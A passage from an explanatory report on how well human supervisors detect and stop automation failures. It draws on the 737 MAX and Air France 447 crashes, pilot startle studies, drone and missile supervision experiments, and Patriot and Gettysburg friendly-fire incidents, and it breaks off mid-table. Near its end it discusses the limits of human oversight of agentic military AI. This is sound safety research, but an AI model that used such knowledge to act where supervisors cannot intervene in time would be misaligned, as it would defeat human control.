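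Boeing kept the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018, it repeated the finding in six internal documents, which gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and described a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and two of the programme's most senior managers said they had not known about the finding.

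The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but the wording about ten seconds is Boeing's. One pilot's slow response in a simulator is weak evidence of how common such responses are, but it shows that they occur even among professional test pilots.

Boeing's engineers also discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. In June 2016, one wrote that this was probably not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabilizer far out of position. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one.

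### Three crews with the same fault

Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on at least three passenger flights. Two of them crashed, killing 346 people. The times below come from flight recorder data in the preliminary accident reports, as cited by the NTSB.

| | Flight before the Lion Air crash | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read too high by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
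| First automatic nose-down movement lasted | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew first trimmed against it | After it ended | After it ended | About 3 seconds after it ended |
| Cutout switches | Used after several movements | Not used | Used after the second movement |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

All three crews took longer than four seconds to trim against MCAS. The Ethiopian captain took about 12 seconds from when the stabilizer began to move, and both Lion Air crews took at least 10. They may have pulled on the control column sooner, but that does not stop the stabilizer.

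The crew of Lion Air 610 still had minutes left after their first reactions, so slow first reactions do not explain everything. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept trimming it back up without identifying the cause, but did not fully correct the last few movements. Meanwhile, the first officer was asking air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed.

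The crew of the aircraft's previous flight eventually noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain diagnosed the problem by switching the electric trim off and then on again. The problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the trim off for good. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. The NTSB does not list the stabilizer's movements among the problems he reported.

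The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches, but the stabilizer was still far out of position when they used them. The switches stopped MCAS but also cut off the electric motor the crew needed to bring the nose back up. They then had to turn a wheel by hand, which the JATR notes takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further out of position the stabilizer is. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

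Switching off the faulty function was not enough for that crew because the harm it had already done remained. They had less time to stop MCAS safely than to stop it at all.

### What the safety board concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Competing alarms add to a crew's workload, narrow their attention, and make it hard to tell which checklist comes first. On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

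The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require manufacturers that assume an immediate and correct pilot response to consider every alert the underlying fault can cause, not only the failure they want to study. The board also asked for cockpit systems that show the crew which action matters most, and for the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

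The JATR wanted manufacturers to provide validated recognition and reaction times for each failure. It also complained that delays in updating the safety assessment rule had allowed manufacturers to use "geriatric guidance". The FAA published a revised rule in August 2024.

The 737 MAX repair relies more on limiting what MCAS can do than on fast pilots, so a pilot who needs 12 seconds to respond now has that time. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabilizer. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer so far that the pilot cannot compensate with the control column.

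### Air France 447: a clear warning and four minutes

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning, so this failure was announced, unlike the MCAS failure. The crew had more than four minutes before impact and could still have flown the aircraft normally.

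One of the pilots said within about two seconds that he had the controls, which would have been an excellent takeover time in a driving simulator. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never recognised the stall, and the pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent, although recovery requires lowering the nose.

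The aircraft's logic made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed became extremely low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correct action look like the cause of the problem.

The French investigators concluded that the failure messages, which appeared one after another on the display, did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. The NTSB later compared this conclusion with the 737 MAX crashes. The pilots took over when the warning prompted them to, but it did not indicate the cause, and they could not work it out in the four minutes they had.

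### Startle and surprise

Researchers distinguish two reactions that may have affected these crews. Startle is a reflex that follows a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and can occur without an intense stimulus, such as when a pilot notices a gauge that reads slightly wrong.

*A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* explains why startle may last longer in an emergency than in daily life. If the person also sees a threat, the reflex can set off or worsen a stress response, which impairs thinking for as long as the threat persists. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, warns that pilots in this state may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

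Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well training prepares pilots for surprises. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies such as a stall, a sudden change of wind and an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as in training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not met before, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on the study.

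The JATR cites this same NASA study for its long reaction times. The two accounts are compatible, because a pilot can respond correctly and still take longer than the certification figures allow. The same pilots flew both versions, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. They knew the procedures but had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven said that pilots must learn to recognise an emergency.

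Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise by having twenty airline pilots recover from the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once when they anticipated it and once when it surprised them. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when surprised. Landman and colleagues had expected this, on the theory that a pilot who anticipates a stall already understands the situation when it begins, whereas a surprised pilot must first abandon a wrong idea of what is happening.

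In another experiment, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-800 into a surprise stall. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure, even though the researchers had briefed them on it. This result is a reason to doubt Boeing's assumption that trained crews will follow a memorised procedure. It does not show how many pilots would have crashed, because a pilot who takes the steps in a different order may still recover.

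A comparison of test pilots with airline pilots supports the JATR's objection to certification tests. In one experiment, 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator faced unreliable airspeed readings, much like those on Air France 447. The test pilots, who certify aircraft, took 23 seconds on average to react, and the airline pilots took 43. The sample is small, but both averages are several times longer than four seconds.

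Training can reduce the problem somewhat. Landman (2018) compared pilots whose training was unpredictable and varied with pilots whose training was predictable. The first group later handled an unexpected situation better. The groups did equally well in the control tests and were equally surprised, so the unpredictable training seems to have helped pilots cope with surprise rather than avoid it.

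Another approach is to give pilots something simple to do before they think. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of startle that used a fixed series of callouts. The crew points the nose at the horizon, sets the engines to 80% power and levels the wings before analysing what is wrong and deciding what to do. One test scenario involved iced-over airspeed probes and a lost autopilot at high altitude. The method gives the crew time by putting the aircraft into a stable condition that should be safe for a while whatever the fault is. It would have suited Air France 447 well, but it is less suited to MCAS, which would have kept moving the stabilizer while the crew held the aircraft steady.

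### Why accident files hide successes

The evidence so far makes pilots look worse at handling failures than they are. Burian, in work for NASA, writes that emergencies and abnormal situations occur aboard aircraft every day. In one of her examples, thick smoke filled a cockpit and the displays flickered for over two minutes before going black. The crew landed, and all the passengers got out. In another, a warning lit up at 35,000 feet because of a fault in the system that draws air from the engines. The first officer worked through a checklist, and the flight continued uneventfully.

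Investigators write long reports on crashes but few on flights where the crew handled a malfunction safely. If, to use invented numbers, crews faced 10,000 malfunctions and ten ended in a crash, the accident files would contain only the ten crews that failed, although crews succeeded 99.9% of the time. For example, the crew of the Lion Air flight before the crash solved the problem that killed the next crew, and their flight is famous only because the aircraft crashed on its next one.

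The 99.9% success rate could also mislead. If 9,900 of those malfunctions came with a warning light and a familiar checklist, and all ten crashes came from the other 100, then crews failed in 10% of the unfamiliar cases. Casner's results suggest a split of this kind, with pilots performing very well in rehearsed emergencies and much worse in unfamiliar ones. A high overall success rate is therefore good evidence that trained crews can handle announced, familiar failures, but weak evidence about how they would handle a silent failure that nobody has practised.

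Nobody has measured the second rate well. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues reviewed the research for the FAA in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022) and judged that a formal meta-analysis was not possible, so aviation has no equivalent of the 129 pooled driving studies. They also compared the research with real events that ended well to find out what those crews did right.

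Hancock and colleagues expect checklists to become less adequate as automation advances. A checklist sets out what the crew should do in a given situation, but an advanced aircraft can get into more states than anyone can list. As automation removes the common failures, those that remain will be rarer and less alike, so a crew is less likely to have rehearsed the one it faces.

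## Experiments on targeting and drone supervision

Each air crew in the last section looked after one aircraft, and none had to pick a target. Other researchers have built simulations closer to a weapon operator's job, in which people choose targets with a computer's help, redirect missiles or watch several armed drones. Most of these experiments measure whether people agree with a computer's advice, or how soon a drone that needs help gets it, rather than whether people catch a failure. An operator could do well on both measures and still miss a weapon attacking the wrong vehicle.

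### Advice on what to attack

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people direct a simulated battle. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. With help from a computer, the participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes four versions of that help. In one, the computer listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. In the other three, it recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the top three, or showing only the best. The advice was correct 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

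Correct advice made people's decisions more accurate, and recommendations helped more than facts alone. Reliable recommendations also made decisions faster. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the list of facts. Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990 in an air defence task, where a wrong recommendation about a target's identity did more harm than wrong information about its status. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think people given only facts are protected because they still have to weigh the options themselves, while a recommendation can hide the data it is based on.

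Wrong advice harmed decisions more when the computer was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people who rarely see bad advice stop looking for it. The more accurate computer can still cause fewer errors overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people follow 60% of the wrong advice from the more accurate computer and 40% from the less accurate one. In 100 decisions, they would follow 12 wrong recommendations from the more accurate computer (20 × 0.60) and 16 from the less accurate one (40 × 0.40).

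For decisions about lethal force, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend only moderate automation, with a person making the final decision. They mention THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, as a weapon that automates much of the detection, analysis and choice but leaves the execution under human control. The experiment gives only weak support for relying on that last step, because its participants always made the final decision and still followed wrong advice. Having to work from the facts protected them against this error.

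The experiment measured only agreement with advice. Every trial called for a decision, so nobody had to notice that one was needed.

### Friend or foe

Soldiers on foot can carry a device that sends a query to a person in view. If that person is a friendly soldier with a working transponder, the transponder replies. Otherwise, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

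In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested 24 people with a simulated device for telling friends from enemies. They varied its reliability and told half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance by comparing participants' threshold for treating someone as an enemy with and without the device. Participants who had been told adjusted this threshold more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves.

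That is a good reason to tell crews how often their equipment is wrong. It helps less when nobody knows the error rate, as with a fault that first appears in combat. The experiment also tested judgements about one target at a time, not whether people can stop a machine that has already made its own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment (2024) is much larger, with 9,000 adults in nine countries doing an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to follow it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course would be worrying if it moved operators from the first group to the second, but the survey cannot show that it would, because participants' knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned. The survey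 also measured how members of the public respond to advice, which is weak evidence of how fast a crew would stop a weapon.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

Older Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to the target programmed before launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can accept a new target in flight, so an operator can supervise it after launch. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and reassign them to urgent targets while also handling secondary tasks.

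With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of research on controlling several vehicles, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) take this to mean that one person could manage up to 12 missiles. They attribute this high number to the missiles flying and navigating by themselves, so that the operator only had to decide where they should go.

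The participants were naval personnel, so this experiment is more relevant to weapon crews than most. But they were correcting a plan because a new target had appeared, and the missiles worked, so twelve is an estimate of how many working missiles a person can redirect. The number might be much lower if any missile could choose a wrong target without warning and the operator had to inspect each one.

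Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance dropped markedly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. It may seem odd that someone with 30% of their time free should already be struggling. Queueing theory offers a likely reason. In its simplest model, jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary, and one person deals with them in order. If *u* is the share of time that person is busy, then

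average wait before a job starts = average job length × u ÷ (1 − u)

If jobs take ten seconds on average, a new job waits an average of ten seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 23 seconds at 70%, and 90 seconds at 90%. Jobs wait even though the operator has free time overall, because they sometimes arrive in clusters.

### When two faults arrive together

To see how clustered faults affect a weapon supervisor, suppose an operator needs ten seconds to deal with a faulty drone, including the time to understand the problem and send the command. Each fault leaves 15 seconds before the drone does harm, so the operator can handle a single fault with five seconds to spare.

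An operator who takes ten seconds to stop a drone can meet a 15-second limit when only one drone goes wrong. If two go wrong at the same moment, the operator stops the second after 20 seconds, which is five seconds too late, even without making a mistake.

| Second fault begins | Operator stops the second drone after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment | 20 seconds | 5 seconds too late |
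| 3 seconds later | 17 seconds | 2 seconds too late |
| 5 seconds later | 15 seconds | Just in time |
| 10 seconds later | 10 seconds | No queue |

The order in which an operator responds to faults can also matter. If the operator has 30 seconds to stop the first drone and 15 to stop the second, they can stop both by starting with the second. But this requires knowing about both faults, and how urgent each is, before responding to either.

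Independent faults would rarely start close enough together to cause this problem. If faults came at random every ten minutes on average, the chance of another starting within five seconds would be less than 1%. But drones with the same software can fail together. If ten drones turn on the same friendly vehicles at once, this operator stops only one in time. The operator might recognise the second fault in four seconds instead of ten after understanding the first, and would then stop two drones in time. To stop more, the operator would need a single command that stops the whole group, and would have to realise quickly that the drones share a fault.

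### How many drones one person can supervise

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built such waiting into a formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle. The earlier version, from research on ground robots, was

vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can operate unattended for 110 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, one person can in theory supervise 12 drones.

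The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time a drone waits to the interaction time:

vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of ten seconds reduces the estimated number of drones one person can supervise from 12 to six. Cummings and Mitchell regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person will supervise well.

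In an experiment to measure how long drones wait for an operator's attention, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The software recorded when a drone needed attention and what the operator was doing at the time.

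| Why the drone was waiting | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator had apparently not noticed | 263.7 seconds |

Failure to notice problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, more than queues did. In typical cases, a participant forgot to arm and fire at a target, leaving the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area without trying to turn it away.

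It is unclear from the paper whether these times are averages for each wait or totals for a session, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed when the operator was doing nothing, but some of these operators may have been thinking. The large share of unnoticed problems is more informative than the 263.7 seconds.

Participants used one of four versions of the software. One version, intended to prevent overload, highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested changes to the schedule. In the busier session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and more drones queued for attention than with the simple timeline version. Only three people used each version, so the comparison could easily come out differently with other participants.

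In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waiting still reduced the predicted number of drones by 36% in the busier session, compared with up to 67% for the other versions. The operator was supposed to check whether each shot was appropriate. Cummings and Mitchell report how long drones waited but not how many wrong shots operators vetoed, so their experiment gives no estimate of how well a 30-second veto works as a safeguard.

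### Approval or veto

In this research, "management by consent" means the operator must approve each action (in the loop), and "management by exception" means the operator can only veto actions (on the loop).

In 2002, Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four simulated drones, and compared automation that needs a person's approval before acting with automation that acts unless a person vetoes it. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, requiring approval led to better performance, better situation awareness and more trust. More automation made people perform worse.

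By contrast, Cummings and Mitchell (2006) found that the veto arrangement improved performance when people had to schedule and carry out tasks for several drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also report that performance under approval could fall sharply as the workload rose. The results may both be right, because approval keeps the operator involved, which helps when there is time to consider each proposal, but it also adds to the operator's workload.

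These experiments measure performance over the whole mission, but a commander may care far more about one kind of mistake. Suppose that a weapon proposes 100 attacks, five of them on the wrong target, and that the operator has time to examine 80% of them and judges those correctly. Under a veto, one wrong attack is likely to go ahead, and no sound attack is delayed. Under approval, none of the wrong attacks goes ahead, but 19 of the 95 sound ones don't happen in time. The veto would score better in an experiment that counts completed attacks. The 19 lost shots could be fatal to a ship under missile attack, but the one wrong attack matters more when a drone is hunting vehicles near a village.

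Approval has this advantage only if the operator examines the proposals. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) tested people with four, six and eight armed drones that proposed their own plans, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. The drones were usually right, and operators got used to accepting their plans. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators destroyed more objects that were not targets when there was more automation. The final design allowed only four drones per operator. If an operator approves everything, all five wrong attacks in the example go ahead, just as they would if the operator had a veto and never used it.

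### Four hours with little to do

Unlike the participants in these simulations, real drone crews often aren't busy. A Predator operator's shift can last 12 hours, most of it spent watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, reproduced some of this boredom. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. They sat three to a room but had separate missions. The software prompted them to review a new plan only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they had only four targets to find in the session. Participants could use their phones, read books, snack and go online.

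Participants spent 44% of the time distracted (not looking at the simulation), 34% concentrating on it, and 22% looking at it while doing something else. Their concentration declined over the first three hours, even though a video camera was recording them and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card. They also did more than the mission required, using the controls for about 11% of the session when 5% or less was needed.

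The best performer paid attention most of the time. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can cope with boredom by switching their attention efficiently. They describe the runner-up as checking the screen periodically and paying just enough attention to help when necessary.

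That works for finding targets over several hours, because a target found two minutes late still counts. It would be risky with a weapon that leaves the operator only 15 seconds to intervene. If stopping a failing drone takes ten seconds, the operator has to look at the screen within five seconds of the first sign of failure. Someone who repeatedly watches for two minutes and looks away for one will be too late for about 31% of failures. Watching for 12 seconds and looking away for six reduces that to about 6%, although the operator is still distracted for a third of the time. Both figures assume that the operator recognises every failure at a glance, so real results would be worse. The length of each distraction matters far more here than the total, and Mastracchio and colleagues call for research on how often people should switch and for how long.

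The experiment included no weapon failures. It measured attention, responses to prompts, and how quickly people found and destroyed targets. The published summary says that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, which would ordinarily mean that people got faster. But the same sentence reports the decline in attention, so "decreased" may instead mean that responses got worse.

### Waiting to see whether the robot recovers

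One experiment comes closer to measuring whether people catch failures, although it used an unarmed robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel networks. Each participant could intervene once per network by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the people, not the robot.

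In each recording the robot eventually failed. The researchers set the reference time for stepping in at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a chosen point. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators. The experienced operators knew that the robot could often free itself, and gave it time to do so. One participant with intermediate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

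This patience helped in tunnel exploration. The robot covered more ground after experienced operators intervened than after novices did, and the novices' help did not significantly improve on leaving the robot alone. The experienced operators also chose better points to send it to. But a stuck robot does no harm while its supervisor waits. Someone who has often seen a weapon correct its own aim or drop a doubtful track may also wait, and 10 to 20 seconds is longer than some weapons allow for intervention. Experience might therefore improve an operator's interventions but also delay them.

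One of the four failures was much less visible than the others. At an intersection, the robot took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter unexplored one. It kept moving normally and reported no problem, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. A weapon pursuing the wrong target could similarly appear to be working well. The comparison is limited because the mistake came late in the run, when many participants may already have used their only intervention, and because choosing a poor route is less alarming than attacking friendly forces. However, the participants knew they were meant to look for difficulties, which should have made them more alert than a crew on an ordinary watch.

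Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, the intermediate group at 4.2 and experienced operators at 6.8. Eight of the 27 participants did not answer fully, so these averages come from few people. The timing statistics also seem to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The study included only five experienced operators, so it is better evidence that some people wait than of how long experts usually wait.

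Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. It could not have done so at the intersection because it had not detected a problem there.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured how long a trained crew takes to stop a realistic autonomous weapon that fails without warning. The table shows how closely each one matches these conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | What it measured |
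|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 people | Whether they agreed with right and wrong advice |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 people | How far they relied on an identification device |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 US Navy personnel | How well they redirected working missiles |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 people, mostly with military or pilot training | How long drones waited for attention |
| Mastracchio and colleagues | 30 people | Attention and responses to prompts over four hours |
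| Jiang and colleagues | 27 people, five of them experienced | When and how well they corrected a failing robot |

Armed forces may have run such trials and kept the results secret. Some public research involves real crews, but the researchers asked them about their work instead of timing it. In interviews, 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators discussed the challenges of supervising the system, including understanding how it works, combining critical information, and avoiding fixation on one thing at the expense of others. These accounts fit the laboratory results well, but they do not show how many seconds crews take to intervene or what share of failures they catch.

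The missing figures are harder to obtain for newer AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own sources and tools and often retaining information from earlier work. The United States launched one such system, Agent Network, in June 2026 to scan military intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

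Richard and colleagues found that established tests rest on eight assumptions that such systems weaken, including that a person can supervise them. They warn that these systems can leave operators with more to supervise, less time to intervene and a less accurate idea of what the machine is doing. But they did not assess methods for testing supervision, because this would require experiments with people, which their review did not cover, and a stable system to compare people's reliance against. A system that keeps learning from its own work may behave differently a week after the test, and the crew's measured response time would then apply to an earlier version of it.

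Even with a stable weapon, the experiment would need many crews, because each can be surprised only about once. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than 5% of failures of a given kind, researchers would need about 59 crews that had never seen that kind of failure, and all of them would have to catch it. If any crew missed it, the researchers would have to test more. They would also have to count false alarms, since a crew that always stopped the weapon would pass the test.

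## What happened when supervised weapons went wrong

Accidents are the closest substitute for the missing experiment, and for five shootings we can roughly work out who could have seen the error and how long they had. In three, a person decided to fire at an aircraft the crew had misidentified, so these cases are mainly about approval. In the other two, a weapon seems to have fired when nobody meant it to.

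### One second at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, a South African Army training ground. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, which has two 35 mm barrels. By most published accounts, several guns in a row were firing at ground targets under manual control. The crew of the gun at the end of the row had just cleared a jam when the gun swung sideways and fired along the line.

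Each of the gun's two barrels fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the gun fires about 18 a second. According to early press reports, it emptied both of its 250-round magazines, which would take about 27 seconds. Later accounts describe a burst of 20 rounds or fewer, which would take about a second. These accounts are more detailed, and if they are right, a supervisor could have done almost nothing. Everyone nearby could see the first sign of the failure, which was the gun's movement. But nobody was ready to stop the gun, and the burst was probably over before anyone taken by surprise could act.

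Extra time to intervene would have helped only if it came between the gun's movement and its first shot. A physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other guns would have worked without anyone having to react.

Early reports said the gun's computer might have caused the Lohatlha accident, but the military inquiry blamed a mechanical fault. If the gun was under manual control, no software chose the soldiers as targets, so the accident is a poor example of an autonomous weapon picking the wrong target, although people often cite it as one. It does show how little a person can do about a runaway gun at close range.

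### One minute over Kuwait

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had much longer to decide. Two Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait, and the battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the second jet began its descent, the Patriot system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent it an electronic query, got no answer and fired.

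That wrong symbol was the first visible sign of the error, and only people looking at a Patriot screen could see it. The Tornado's crew did not know anything was wrong. The transponder that should have answered the query had a fault, probably in its power supply, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery tracking the aircraft had a silent failure at the same time.

Published accounts of how long the Patriot crew had to decide range from less than ten seconds to about a minute. The best evidence is the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which gives about one minute, because the inquiry board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. FlightGlobal (2004) gives less than a minute and reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

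The shorter figure probably applies to a different task. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an engagement in automatic mode, but the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. *Patriot Wars*, the most detailed insider account of the 2003 accidents, gives no decision time for the Tornado shootdown.

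The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the wrong classification and the jet's destruction, but cites no source. If the interceptor averaged 1,000 metres a second over the 25 km that FlightGlobal reports, it flew for about 25 seconds. That would leave more than two and a half minutes before launch, so either the three-minute figure is wrong or the crew's one minute started some time after the symbol appeared.

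The crew might have avoided the mistake by waiting. The inquiry board thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed, even if the crew had noticed nothing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and this crew believed a missile was heading for its radar.

The crew also had little means of checking the symbol. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Cove argues that this picture could have shown the crew that the supposed missile was one of a pair of aircraft, and that the other aircraft's transponder was working.

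The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a cause, although a power failure might have kept the Tornado from responding in that mode too. A longer wait would probably have prevented the shot, but the crew might have been just as convinced of the threat after another minute looking at the same screen.

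### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how they arranged this and how it went wrong ten days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and helped investigate the accidents.

The commanders left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not shoot.

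On 2 April 2003 a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Only the standby setting had kept the system from firing, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

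The interceptor searched for a nonexistent missile but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites an official summary that gives a different version. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, and seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others involved more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

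The two versions differ more than they should, given that both come from official investigators or people who worked with them. An order to make launchers ready amounted to an order to fire, so a short summary could easily have reported one as the other. The disagreement over whether the track was a ghost or the jet is harder to reconcile. Hawley's version is more useful because it explains why a launch followed, while the summary does not explain what fooled the operators. However, his version is one man's account from 14 years later.

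Neither version gives the number of seconds between the order and the launch. An Army board later concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to end the engagement while the interceptor was in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight, and his objection is persuasive because someone who believes a ballistic missile is coming has no reason to call back an interceptor, even one that nobody meant to launch. Central Command, which ran the war, decided against disciplinary action.

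The Army later gave the Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must consent to each engagement. Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the setting. Weapon Safe blocks automatic fire as the standby order did, but making a launcher ready no longer removes the block.

### Five minutes without an order

In the last hour of 21 December 2024 (UTC), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* for cruise missiles. The *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the carrier's strike group, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and cruise missiles. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. The times below come from Air Force Times, and other details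 from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier that evening | The data link that shares positions between ships and jets is down for about three hours |
| Shortly before the shots | A helicopter lands on the *Gettysburg*, which has to reduce its radar coverage |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
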